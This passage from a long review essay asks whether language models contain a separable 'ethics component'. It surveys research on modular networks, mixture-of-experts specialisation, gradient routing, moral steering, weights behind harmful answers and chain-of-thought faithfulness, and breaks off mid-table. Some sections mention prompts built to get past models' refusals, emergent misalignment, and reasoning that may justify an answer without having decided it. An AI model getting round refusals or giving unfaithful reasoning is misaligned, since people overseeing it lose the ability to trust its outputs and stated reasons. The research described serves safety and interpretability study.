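$R$ is the number of modules and $p(m)$ is the share of the work that goes to module $m$. With four modules, $C$ is 0 if each does a quarter of the work and 1 if any of them does none. The other failure is poor specialisation, in which every module contributes a little to every rule. A network that activates its modules at random has neither collapse nor specialisation, so a tester has to measure both.

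The trained networks divided the work better than random activation would have, but much worse than networks in which Mittal and colleagues assigned each rule to a module by hand. Both failures got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing the active module from the rule's label alone helped a little. The hand-assigned networks also usually gave the best answers, so ordinary training did not produce a clean division of labour even though one would usually have improved performance.

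The modular networks slightly outperformed networks with no modules, even though their modules were poorly specialised. So a developer who adds an ethics module and sees better scores cannot conclude from the scores that the module is handling the ethics.

### Modules that have names

The modules in those experiments had no names, though there was a sensible way to divide the work among them. A neural module network assigns each module a specific operation. Given the sentence "All the dogs are black" and a pair of photographs, it assembles a small program from its modules. "Find" should locate every dog, "filter" should keep only the black ones, and "count" should count each group so that the network can compare the totals. The program appears to explain how the network got its answer.

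In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues checked whether each module did its named job. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should have selected. The researchers compared these with the boxes to which the module gave a probability above 0.5. They scored the match with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a module selects most of the right objects and few wrong ones. This score, which they call "module-wise faithfulness", measures whether a module does its named job, but not whether the final answer depends on that module's output.

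| Version of the network | Correct answers | All modules (F1) | "find" | "filter" | "relocate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Counter that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| The same, with practice on labelled objects | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
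| The same, with the rest of the sentence hidden | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Highest possible score | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The network with the most accurate answers had the least faithful modules. Its "count" module was a flexible neural network with access to the image features, so it could learn to find and filter objects itself. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but "count" still returned the correct number, three. Training rewarded only correct final answers, so it did little to improve "find".

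Subramanian and colleagues improved the modules by removing these shortcuts. They limited the counter to adding up the probabilities it received, so it had to rely on "find" and "filter". They also trained those two modules directly on a different set of pictures in which the correct objects were labelled. In an ordinary language model, the numbers that represent "car" in "red car" also carry information about "red", so "find" can pick out the red cars and leave "filter" with nothing to do. They prevented this by hiding the other words.

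The "relocate" module, which should move from one object to a related one, scored 0.27 in the original network and 0.21 in the best version. Its targets were often small things that are hard to draw a box around, such as a tongue, which lowers its maximum possible score. It also had no labelled training examples of its own. Even "find" scored well below its possible 0.89, in a network built specifically to make it do its job.

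Subramanian and colleagues also ran tests with questions about written passages. A module called "extract-answer" could skip the reasoning steps and predict the answer directly. Removing it made the other modules more faithful but lowered the network's score from 63.5 to 60.8. Training the modules on their intermediate outputs nearly halved the error in those outputs, from 11.2 to 6.5, and slightly raised the score. When the researchers removed the modules for sorting and comparing, the "find" module did some of their work, and the error rose to 8.4.

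An ethics module could fail in the same ways. If the part of the network that writes the answer can also read the user's request, it has the information it needs to make the moral judgement itself, and the ethics module's output can become meaningless without making the network less accurate. The remedy would be to train the module with labels for its own verdicts and design the rest of the network to depend on those verdicts.

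### Which experts do the work in a language model?

Reblitz-Richardson probed OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and found no expert in which moral information was concentrated, although people often assume that training such a model produces experts in maths, law and perhaps ethics. Other researchers have examined which experts the router selects for each subject and what happens when those experts are removed.

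Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains. For each domain, they listed the experts the router favoured most in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both divided by the number on either. Two lists of eight experts with seven in common would score 0.78. The average overlap was about 0.87 in all three models. In the layers they examined closely, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30 and 70 per cent of the router's total weight, whatever the domain.

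This analysis grouped ethics with history and religion in a humanities domain, so it could not have picked out a few experts that serve ethics alone. The overlap may also partly reflect the exam, because Wang and colleagues recorded routing at the last token of each prompt by default, and exam questions may all end similarly. They also applied their method to general web text, though.

To test whether the committee matters, they blocked its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to 12 per cent when they blocked the committee in layer 2, and to 3 per cent when they blocked the one in layer 26. In more than a third of cases the model gave no answer. They acknowledge that they did not block an equal number of other experts for comparison, so the result shows that the model needs these experts, but not how much worse it is to lose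 them than to lose others.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) included such a control in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* They tested Command A+, a 218-billion-weight open model from the company Cohere. Each layer has 128 experts, of which the router picks eight per token, plus one that is always active. They ran labelled text through the model and chose six "families" of 16 experts that the router used disproportionately for one kind of text. Three families were for capabilities (maths, code and general reasoning) and three for languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish). They pre-registered the families and their supposed roles, fixing them in advance so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

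They then masked one family at a time. Masking sets the router's scores for those experts to minus infinity in every layer, which forces it to choose others. The harm is the increase in the model's loss, $\Delta$, measured in nats. A rise of 1 nat means that the model gives the correct text, on average, a little over a third of the probability per token that it gave before. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

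$$\Delta_{\text{own}} > \mu_{\text{random}} + 2\sigma_{\text{random}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max \Delta_{\text{other}} \le \tfrac{1}{3}\,\Delta_{\text{own}}$$

The first condition requires that masking the family harms its own kind of text more than masking 16 random experts does. Salomone and colleagues drew about ten random sets, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the harm from masking these sets. The second condition, selectivity, requires that the worst harm to any other kind of text be at most a third of the harm to the family's own. For this condition, they compared languages with languages and capabilities with capabilities. In a stricter version of the test, the conditions had to hold even at the unfavourable ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals.

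| Family | Harm to its own text (nats) | Limit of the random control | Worst harm to other text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Passes both versions |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Passes the simple version by 0.002 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Not selective |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Passes the simple version only |
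| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | Misses selectivity by 0.009 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No worse than random |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict test. Removing it cut the model's per-token probability for correct Arabic text to about a sixth of what it had been, and did less than a quarter as much harm to English. For five of the six families, removing the family damaged its own kind of text more than removing random experts did, so most of the experts mattered for their own text, but they also mattered for other text.

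The other verdicts depended on the test. Spanish looked like a module on one set of passages, but on Wikipedia articles, masking it also harmed Arabic. Maths looked separate when Salomone and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions. When they had the model solve problems, masking the maths family lowered its score by 16 percentage points in maths and 11 in general reasoning, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively. Masking the code family had no effect on the model's performance on 60 programming problems, but it made the text of such problems much harder for the model to predict.

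The main result held when they repeated the test on a version of the model with more precise weights, where Arabic was again the only family to pass. Their routing analysis also found the separate experts for languages and for tasks that earlier work had identified in Qwen3-30B-A3B. This checks the routing analysis but not the masking. The finding by Wang and colleagues shouldn't be generalised too far, because Qwen3 uses much the same experts for physics and for law, but different ones for languages and for tasks.

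Each family appears to consist of the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next, so the test could have missed a module whose expert numbers differ between layers. Salomone and colleagues also did not test any safety experts, so their study doesn't show whether Command A+ has a group of experts that deals with harmful requests.

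Salomone and colleagues say they can't explain why Arabic stands out. They suggest that a router can easily separate it because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas maths, code and general reasoning share the same underlying computations. But Chinese also has its own script, and it failed the test. If their suggestion is right, ethics should resemble maths more than Arabic, because people ask moral questions in the same words they use for everything else.

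Routing figures are a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts they can delete, including how often the router selects an expert and how strongly the expert responds. They tested each statistic on five layers in each of three models, using 200 token positions per layer. At each position they removed the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage. If the statistic tracked importance, removing the top-ranked expert should have done reliably more harm. It did not meet their criterion for this, which corrected for the number of tests, in any of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

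The weight that the router gave an expert for a particular token predicted the harm from removing that expert, but only in the last layer of OLMoE, and no other measure worked. The effect was modest, but detecting it showed that the experiment could find effects of that size. It may have missed smaller ones, because 200 positions leave a wide margin of error.

Redundancy explains much of the result. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts at a position in OLMoE. This raised the loss by an average of at most 0.083 nats in the layers they tested in the first two-thirds of the model, and by 0.431 nats in the last layer. In Command A+, Salomone and colleagues masked up to 32 of the most widely shared experts, and the score on a general exam fell by only about 11 percentage points. An expert that responds strongly to moral text might therefore be dispensable. But these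 are averages over ordinary text, and they could hide an expert that matters a great deal for a few rare requests.

### Evidence for narrow specialists

Some researchers have found specialised experts, but their specialities are much narrower than "maths" or "ethics". In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) collected the passages in which each of several hundred experts had the largest effect on a model's internal numbers. They asked another language model to describe what each set of passages had in common, then tested whether the description could distinguish new passages that activated the expert from passages that didn't. For most experts, the descriptions did so with F1 scores above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in mathematical typesetting, another completes abbreviations from role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 specialises in the provinces and districts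 of Iran.

This is consistent with the finding that different school subjects share experts. An exam question on law and one on biology both contain brackets, conjunctions and word endings, so they may use many of the same narrow experts. Herbst and colleagues did find a few broader experts, such as one in OLMoE that mostly handles patents and legal documents.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect on the next word. For 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote sentences in which the expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most of these sentences, the expert was the largest contributor to that word in its layer or among the top eight. In sentences written for other experts, the router left it inactive about 80 per cent of the time. But OLMoE activates only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight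 shows little more than that the router chose the expert. Herbst and colleagues call the evidence causal, but they calculated each expert's direct contribution to the word and did not test what happens when the expert is removed. Later layers might cancel that contribution, or other experts might make up for its loss.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, blocked individual experts in a model they had built with about 80 million weights. Each of its 8,192 experts is tiny and can push the output in only one direction. They judged about 15 per cent of the experts to be clear specialists. Blocking one expert for words about time lowered the probability of those words by 34 per cent, and blocking one for places lowered the probability of place names by 23 per cent. Blocking the experts they had identified for numbers and connecting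 words did almost nothing, because the router seldom chose those experts on the test prompts.

Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this was a weak control. The model uses at most a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer for any token, so a random one is nearly always idle. Choosing a random expert from the active ones would have been fairer. Still, blocking the right expert had a large and specific effect, which shows that a single expert can have a job that matters to the output. In this case, the job was to make certain words more likely. A similar search might find an expert that makes the vocabulary of blame more likely, but that would not make it a component that decides whether to answer.

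### Training a module to do one job

Ordinary training adjusts all the weights to reduce the error in the final output, so it can produce any division of labour that reduces that error, including one in which the named modules are useless. Some specialisation arises anyway, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, but a developer who wants a particular module to do a particular job has to train it for that job.

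One way to make modules specialise is to control which data each one sees. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Gururangan and colleagues that assigned one expert in each layer to each domain of text. Disabling a domain's expert then gave roughly the model that would have resulted from never training on that domain. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi and colleagues also train for specialisation. Salomone and colleagues cite that paper as showing clean modules in a model trained to have them.

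Cloud and colleagues use all of the network to process every example but restrict which part of it can learn from the example. After each example, training calculates a gradient for every weight, which indicates how the error would change if that weight changed. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by zero. In simplified form, the change to a weight $w$ after example $z$ is

$$\Delta w = -\eta \, m_w(z) \, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial w}$$

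where $L$ is the error, $\eta$ is the size of the step, and the mask $m_w(z)$ is 1 if this example may change this weight and 0 if it may not. If the mask lets only one region learn from texts about viruses, knowledge about viruses should accumulate there.

Cloud and colleagues' first test also used handwritten digits. A network had to compress each picture into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16, and added a penalty that discouraged the network from using more numbers than it needed. They then trained a separate decoder that received only the last 16. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so that half lacked most of the information about the low digits. A network trained without routing on one group of digits can also reconstruct the other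 group fairly well, so the split did not come from the pictures themselves.

The method also worked on words. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues restricted what the model learned from the word "California" to a single internal number in most layers. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted those words. Increasing the number made the model write about California. They call this spread to related material absorption. It matters because nobody can label every harmful document in a training set. A filter misses the unlabelled ones, but with absorption, much of what the model learns from them may still end up in the chosen region.

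To check this by ablation, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, routed what it learned from stories about forests and trees into extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. With only some of those stories labelled, the model lost more of its ability with such stories than models made with the other methods they tried, including filtering out the labelled stories. The lost ability was also harder to restore by further training. They report that the approach also works on a model with 700 million weights.

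The separation makes a model worse at predicting text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared gradient routing with a successor, SGTM, as ways to isolate knowledge that a developer may want to delete. A model trained with gradient routing ended up predicting text about as well as a model trained on loosely filtered data did after a fifth of its training. SGTM gave a better trade-off between removing the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models and proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

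Most of these modules hold knowledge, and researchers test them by deleting a module and checking whether its knowledge disappears. An ethics component, by contrast, is supposed to stay in place and affect what the system does. In the closest experiment by Cloud and colleagues, an agent learned to walk to two kinds of square in a grid, called "diamond" and "ghost". They trained a separate module for each behaviour, with labels for as little as 1 per cent of the data. When they deleted the ghost module, the agent headed for diamonds, so the modules did influence its choices.

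A developer could try the same with examples of refusals and see whether deleting the resulting module makes the model comply with harmful requests. Absorption might then be a problem, because a region that learns from moral examples could also take in nearby knowledge of medicine, law or violence, and deleting it would damage those abilities too. The module would affect the model's decisions but still fail the selectivity rule that Salomone and colleagues applied to Command A+.

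## Does an ordinary language model contain an ethics component of its own?

Few language models get the training that Cloud and colleagues used to confine one kind of knowledge to one region. If an ordinary model has an ethics component, nobody planned it, and researchers would have to find it among millions of neurons that do other things.

### Modules that form for other abilities

Components of this kind seem to form for some abilities. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Pengrui Han and colleagues at MIT looked for components for four abilities that neuroscientists have linked to different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and logic), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

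The models did 46 tasks, each made up of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". To find the neurons behind the difference, the researchers used attribution patching. This method estimates how the answer would change if one neuron's activation were swapped for its value on the other prompt. Making every swap separately would take more than a million runs per task, but the estimate needs only a few calculations for each pair:

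$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts. The margin $m$ is the model's score for the correct continuation minus its score for the other, before the model converts scores into probabilities. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activation raises $m$ by 0.2. Its attribution is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. A neuron's attribution is zero if it has no effect on $m$, even if it responds strongly to plurals, or if its activation is the same on both prompts.

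The formula assumes that the effect of a swap is proportional to its size, which is only roughly true, so Han and colleagues checked the results by ablation. They took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model. While the model did a second task, they set each of these neurons to the activation it would have had on the other prompt in the second task's pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

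| Domain of the altered neurons | Example of a task | Fall on other tasks in the domain (points) | Fall on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Choosing "is" or "are" | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | Adding two numbers | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | Predicting whether an object floats | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | Inferring how someone feels | 7.9 | 2.0 |

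This is good evidence for an emergent module. Each comparison altered the same number of neurons, all important for some task, which is a harder test than a comparison with random neurons that may be idle. The neurons also had to matter for tasks the researchers had not used to find them. Han and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2, an older model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. The search separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another, so the grouping in the larger models is unlikely to come from the prompts' vocabulary alone.

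The size of the effect depends on the type of ablation, because the swapped-in activations push the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also replaced the activations with averages. The fall within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and within social reasoning from 5.6 to 1.9. The damage was still greater within each domain than outside it, but the model could apparently keep much of its performance without these neurons.

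Ethics was not one of the four domains. Two of the nine social tasks involved norms, and in one of them the model had to label behaviour as moral or immoral, such as letting a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake. The study averages these tasks with others about emotions, beliefs and social roles, so it can't show whether moral judgement has its own neurons. The evidence was also weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between social tasks and other tasks was not statistically significant when Han and colleagues tested it separately. To support an ethics module, a similar experiment would have to show that neurons found with questions about broken promises matter more for judging cruelty than for working out what someone wants.

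### An inventory of ethics-labelled neurons

In their audit, Dasdan and colleagues studied moral questions directly but did not alter any neurons. They gave Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct 17 classic dilemmas and questions about policy or the nature of morality, 6 role-playing scenarios and 31 versions of the trolley problem. In that problem, someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Fifteen versions changed the mechanism for diverting the trolley, and 16 changed who the people were.

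About 5 per cent of the neurons in the tool's lists had ethical descriptions, and this share hardly differed between the four groups of prompts. When Dasdan and colleagues sorted the neurons by strength of activation, however, the first ethics-labelled neuron had a median rank of third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the others. In the trolley prompts, ethics labels were also about four times as common in the top ten as in the whole list, or roughly two neurons in ten.

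A concrete choice about whom to harm may engage the model's moral reasoning more than an abstract question does, which Dasdan and colleagues propose as an explanation to test. But trolley prompts also mention people being killed, so neurons that respond to words about death and harm could rank highly without any moral reasoning. The researchers say their design can't separate genuine reasoning from overlapping vocabulary, counting or learned caution. The 31 trolley prompts are also close variants of one another, so they provide less evidence than 31 unrelated dilemmas would.

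The model recommended diverting the trolley in 19 of its 31 responses, advised against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. Nothing in the audit connects these answers to the ethics-labelled neurons.

### Steering moral judgements

In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) did intervene on a model, the slightly older Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They wrote 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they calculated the difference between the two sentences' activations at the last token, then added a scaled version of it in ten layers while the model completed one of the sentences. They measured a margin like the one above, the score for permissive words such as "acceptable" minus the score for restrictive words such as "wrong".

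As a control, they applied the same kind of steering to neutral prompts, such as "The capital of France is". They counted a shift on a moral sentence as a success only if it went in the expected direction and was larger than 95 per cent of the shifts on neutral prompts. At the greatest strength, 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1 per cent) passed, but only 10 did at the next strength down. The steering did not change the model's text in any of the 852 neutral comparisons.

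Liga and Yu also report that the number of permissive verdicts rose from 253 to 278, so the model already favoured the permissive words in 89 per cent of cases before they steered it. (They use 278 for the number of pairs that moved in the permissive direction as well, which is not the same as the number with a permissive verdict.)

The threshold for success was a shift of only 0.078, which multiplies the odds of one word over another by $e^{0.078}$, or about 1.08, and would turn an even chance into 52 to 48. In a second experiment, Liga and Yu pushed only the five most responsive neurons in each of two late layers. They reported that every pair "flipped" and that pushing the other way reversed the effect, but a flip required a shift of only 0.039, or 51 to 49 from an even start. They had also tested beforehand which direction of push on each neuron would raise the margin. Some movement in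 that direction was therefore likely for almost any neurons that affect the margin, and the experiment lacked a comparison with random neurons. Liga and Yu list random directions among the controls to try next, and acknowledge that they chose the steering strength using the same pairs on which they report results.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found larger effects, including some on judgements unrelated to ethics. They described 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement. Several open models confused the two. Qwen2.5-7B gave the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from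 −10 to 10. It also tended to rate objects as less valuable when they appeared in descriptions of bad deeds.

To find out whether a moral representation was interfering, Cho and colleagues averaged the model's activations over 48 good actions and 48 bad ones and subtracted one average from the other. Deleting the resulting direction did not give reliable results, so they subtracted it twice:

$$x' = x - 2\,(x \cdot v)\,v$$

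Here $x$ is the list of activations, $v$ is the moral direction scaled to length 1, and $x \cdot v$ measures how far the activations point along it. Subtracting the last term once would set that measurement to zero, but subtracting it twice reverses the sign, so +3 becomes −3. They call this "double ablation", but it is closer to reversing a component's output than to removing the component.

In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. But it improved the model's grammar ratings and its economic ratings, whose correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the most favourable layer. As a control, Cho and colleagues had the model rate things unrelated to value, such as the sizes of animals, and found no consistent change. They report similar results for Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B.

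The moral direction therefore affects the model's judgements, but it isn't as selective as people would expect an ethics module to be, since reversing it also distorts judgements of grammar and price. It doesn't fully control the moral ratings either. If it did, reversing it should have changed their correlation with people's ratings from 0.92 to about −0.92. The ratings still agreed fairly well with people's, perhaps because other directions also carry moral information. Cho and colleagues reversed the direction in one layer at a time, so later layers may also have restored some of what was lost.

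### Choosing between ethical theories

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried to control whether a model uses utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, or deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They tested three older models with 6 or 7 billion weights: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat. In each model, they looked for layers where the same parts of the attention step carried information about both theories, but each theory was associated with different feed-forward neurons. At these "branch points", they blocked the signal from the shared parts to the neurons associated with the unwanted theory.

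They also developed a way to mix the theories. A user supplies two weights that add up to 1, such as $\alpha_U = 0.7$ for utilitarianism and $\alpha_D = 0.3$ for deontology. The method then makes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies

$$k\,(d-u)\cdot h' = \log\frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_U}$$

where $h'$ is the altered list of activations, $u$ and $d$ are directions for the two theories, and $k$ sets the scale. Equal weights make the right-hand side zero, so the activations must point equally far in both directions. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make it −0.85, so they must point further towards utilitarianism. Ordinary steering has no such scale, and users have to find a suitable strength by trial and error.

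Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They report that it shifted responses towards the requested mixture more accurately than recent steering methods did and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Their main measures were whether a response mentioned utilitarianism or deontology, and how likely the model was to continue the phrase "From a" with the name of each theory. They had chosen the feed-forward neurons partly because the neurons' weights lined up with those names in the model's output layer. The intervention might therefore change which theory a response mentions more than it changes the advice. A human evaluation also supported the method, but a response can be framed as utilitarian and still give the advice the model would have given without the intervention.

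### Editing a trade-off

In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Kai Yi Ji (2026) uses small networks built for the experiment to show how an edit can appear to change a model's values when it has done something simpler. In the first test, a network chose between a workshop that a community group had promised to run and another that would help more people. It could also answer factual questions about which workshop had been promised and which would help more people. Before the edit, it always chose the promised workshop.

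Ji then overwrote the weights that identify the question "Which option should the group choose?" with those for "Which option helps more people?" All 12 trained networks switched to the larger workshop in every test conflict. Random edits of the same size caused the switch in 0.28 per cent of cases. The networks still answered both factual questions correctly, so the edit looked like a precise change from valuing promises to valuing benefits.

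A second scoring of the same answers gave a negative result. It assumed that the intended policy was to keep a promise when breaking it would help only one or two more people, and to break it when the gain was three or more. In the small-gain cases, the edited networks kept none of the promises, while the unedited networks kept all of them and networks with random edits kept 96.7 per cent. The edit had replaced the moral question with a factual one rather than making promises count for less in a trade-off. The original scoring missed this because it counted every switch to the larger group as a success.

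For the second experiment, Ji built a model in which the trade-off is explicit. One part reads the descriptions, and another gives each workshop a score equal to the number of people it helps plus a bonus for any commitment. Training had produced bonuses of about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge, which Ji reduced to 2.5 and 4.5. A workshop that helps three people and was promised in the ordinary way then scores 5.5, so the model should keep the promise when the alternative helps five people and break it when the alternative helps six, as it did in a recorded example.

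Across six trained models, the edit produced the intended switch in 100 per cent of the targeted conflicts with ordinary promises and 83.3 per cent of those with formal pledges. Random edits of equal size did so in 47.5 and 6.7 per cent. The edited models also kept as many promises and pledges in the small-gain cases as before. The remaining failures with formal pledges occurred because the models misread numbers, sometimes mistaking a room number for the number of people.

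These two bonuses govern the choices, because changing them changes the decisions in the predicted direction and only in the predicted cases. But Ji designed the model to make them easy to find, and leaves open whether anyone could find their equivalent in an ordinary language model.

### The weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding a specialised part in ordinary language models, although that part helps produce harmful answers. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. They identified weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These made up 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of each model, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the smallest.

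Harmfulness scores then fell sharply, even on prompts designed to get past the models' refusals. The effect also carried over between types of harm. Setting the weights identified from malware examples to zero, for instance, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. Removing random weights of similar magnitude, or the weights ranked just below the selected ones, did not have this effect. The models kept most of their other abilities but became somewhat worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

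The models with these weights altered could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, although the researchers sometimes had to get past a refusal to see this. The weights therefore shouldn't be called an ethics module. Orgad and colleagues found largely separate sets of weights for producing harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it. Other experiments have weakened a model's refusals without removing its ability to recognise harm. The abilities that people might group as a model's ethics can thus fail separately, and a model that can explain why a request is dangerous may still comply with it.

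The selected weights are also necessary for the harmful answers but not sufficient to produce them. When Orgad and colleagues kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model stopped working. When they removed the selected weights instead, further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so much of the underlying knowledge had survived in the rest of the network.

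Safety training may create this separation. The separation was clearer in models trained to refuse harmful requests than in their earlier versions, which had learned mainly to predict text. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training, it grew clearer after the model was trained to prefer acceptable responses over unacceptable ones. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that more training of any kind might explain part of the difference.

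Not all bad behaviour depends on the same weights. Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, sometimes start behaving badly on unrelated questions, a problem known as emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights for harmful answers did not prevent this problem, and that another small set of weights contributes to it.

### Steering a decision and making it

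A steering experiment shows that changing part of a model can change its output, but it doesn't show that this part normally decides the output. The formula for attribution patching multiplies how much a neuron's activation varies between two cases by how strongly the margin responds to that neuron. Steering mainly tests the second factor. A direction with the same value for every moral question could not explain why a model answers them differently, but a researcher who changed that value enough might still switch the model's answer from "wrong" to "acceptable".

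The directions that Liga and Yu and Cho and colleagues used do vary between moral cases, because the researchers built them from such differences. For a direction like this, the useful quantity is its share of the natural difference between two answers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{m_{\text{swap}} - m_{\text{alt}}}{m_{\text{orig}} - m_{\text{alt}}}$$

Suppose that $m$ is 2 for a lie that saves lives, which favours "acceptable", and −4 for a lie that saves face, which favours "wrong", a difference of 6 points. A researcher runs the second prompt but sets the direction to the value it had on the first. If $m$ rises from −4 to −3.7, the direction accounts for 0.3 of the 6 points, or 5 per cent. If the effect stays proportional, steering with a change 20 times as large could raise $m$ to 2 and reverse the verdict, even though 95 per cent of the original difference came from elsewhere.

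The location of the intervention also matters. Liga and Yu's five-neuron experiment used layers close to the output, where changes may affect the choice of words after earlier layers have largely formed the judgement. Ji similarly distinguishes editing a model successfully from finding where its original computation happens, and cites a study by Hase and colleagues in which tracing where a model seemed to process a fact did not reveal which layer was best to edit.

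Moral considerations can control a model's answers even without a compact ethics component. In a hypothetical model, 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 to a score, and the model refuses a request when the total is above 5. With all of them active, the score is 10. Removing 100 lowers it to 9, so the model still refuses, but removing all 1,000 makes it comply. The neurons govern the refusal as a group, although no single neuron does. The modules that Han and colleagues found are similarly spread out, with more than a thousand neurons per task scattered through layers that also serve other domains.

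Such a set may also include neurons used for medicine or law, so a developer would find it hard to inspect the model's ethics separately or to replace them without affecting its answers on those subjects.

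## Does a checking or moral-reasoning step decide the answer or follow it?

Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, which seems much easier to inspect than neurons scattered across a model's layers. If a user asks for a threatening letter, the model might write that the letter could frighten someone, cite a policy against harassment, check a draft against the policy and then refuse.

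The model draws on both the user's request and its own reasoning as it writes the answer, so the request alone can lead to a refusal. The moral reasoning might determine the answer, shift it in some cases, or merely justify an answer the model would have given anyway. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that the answer depended on it.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

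Many tests of faithfulness go back to Lanham and colleagues (2023). *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model did not need the reasoning. A planted mistake that carries through to the answer shows that the answer depended on the reasoning. The results varied between models and tasks.

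Much of that variation may come from how hard the task is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that the open model Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly. They altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

| Test | Accuracy before the change | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
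| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

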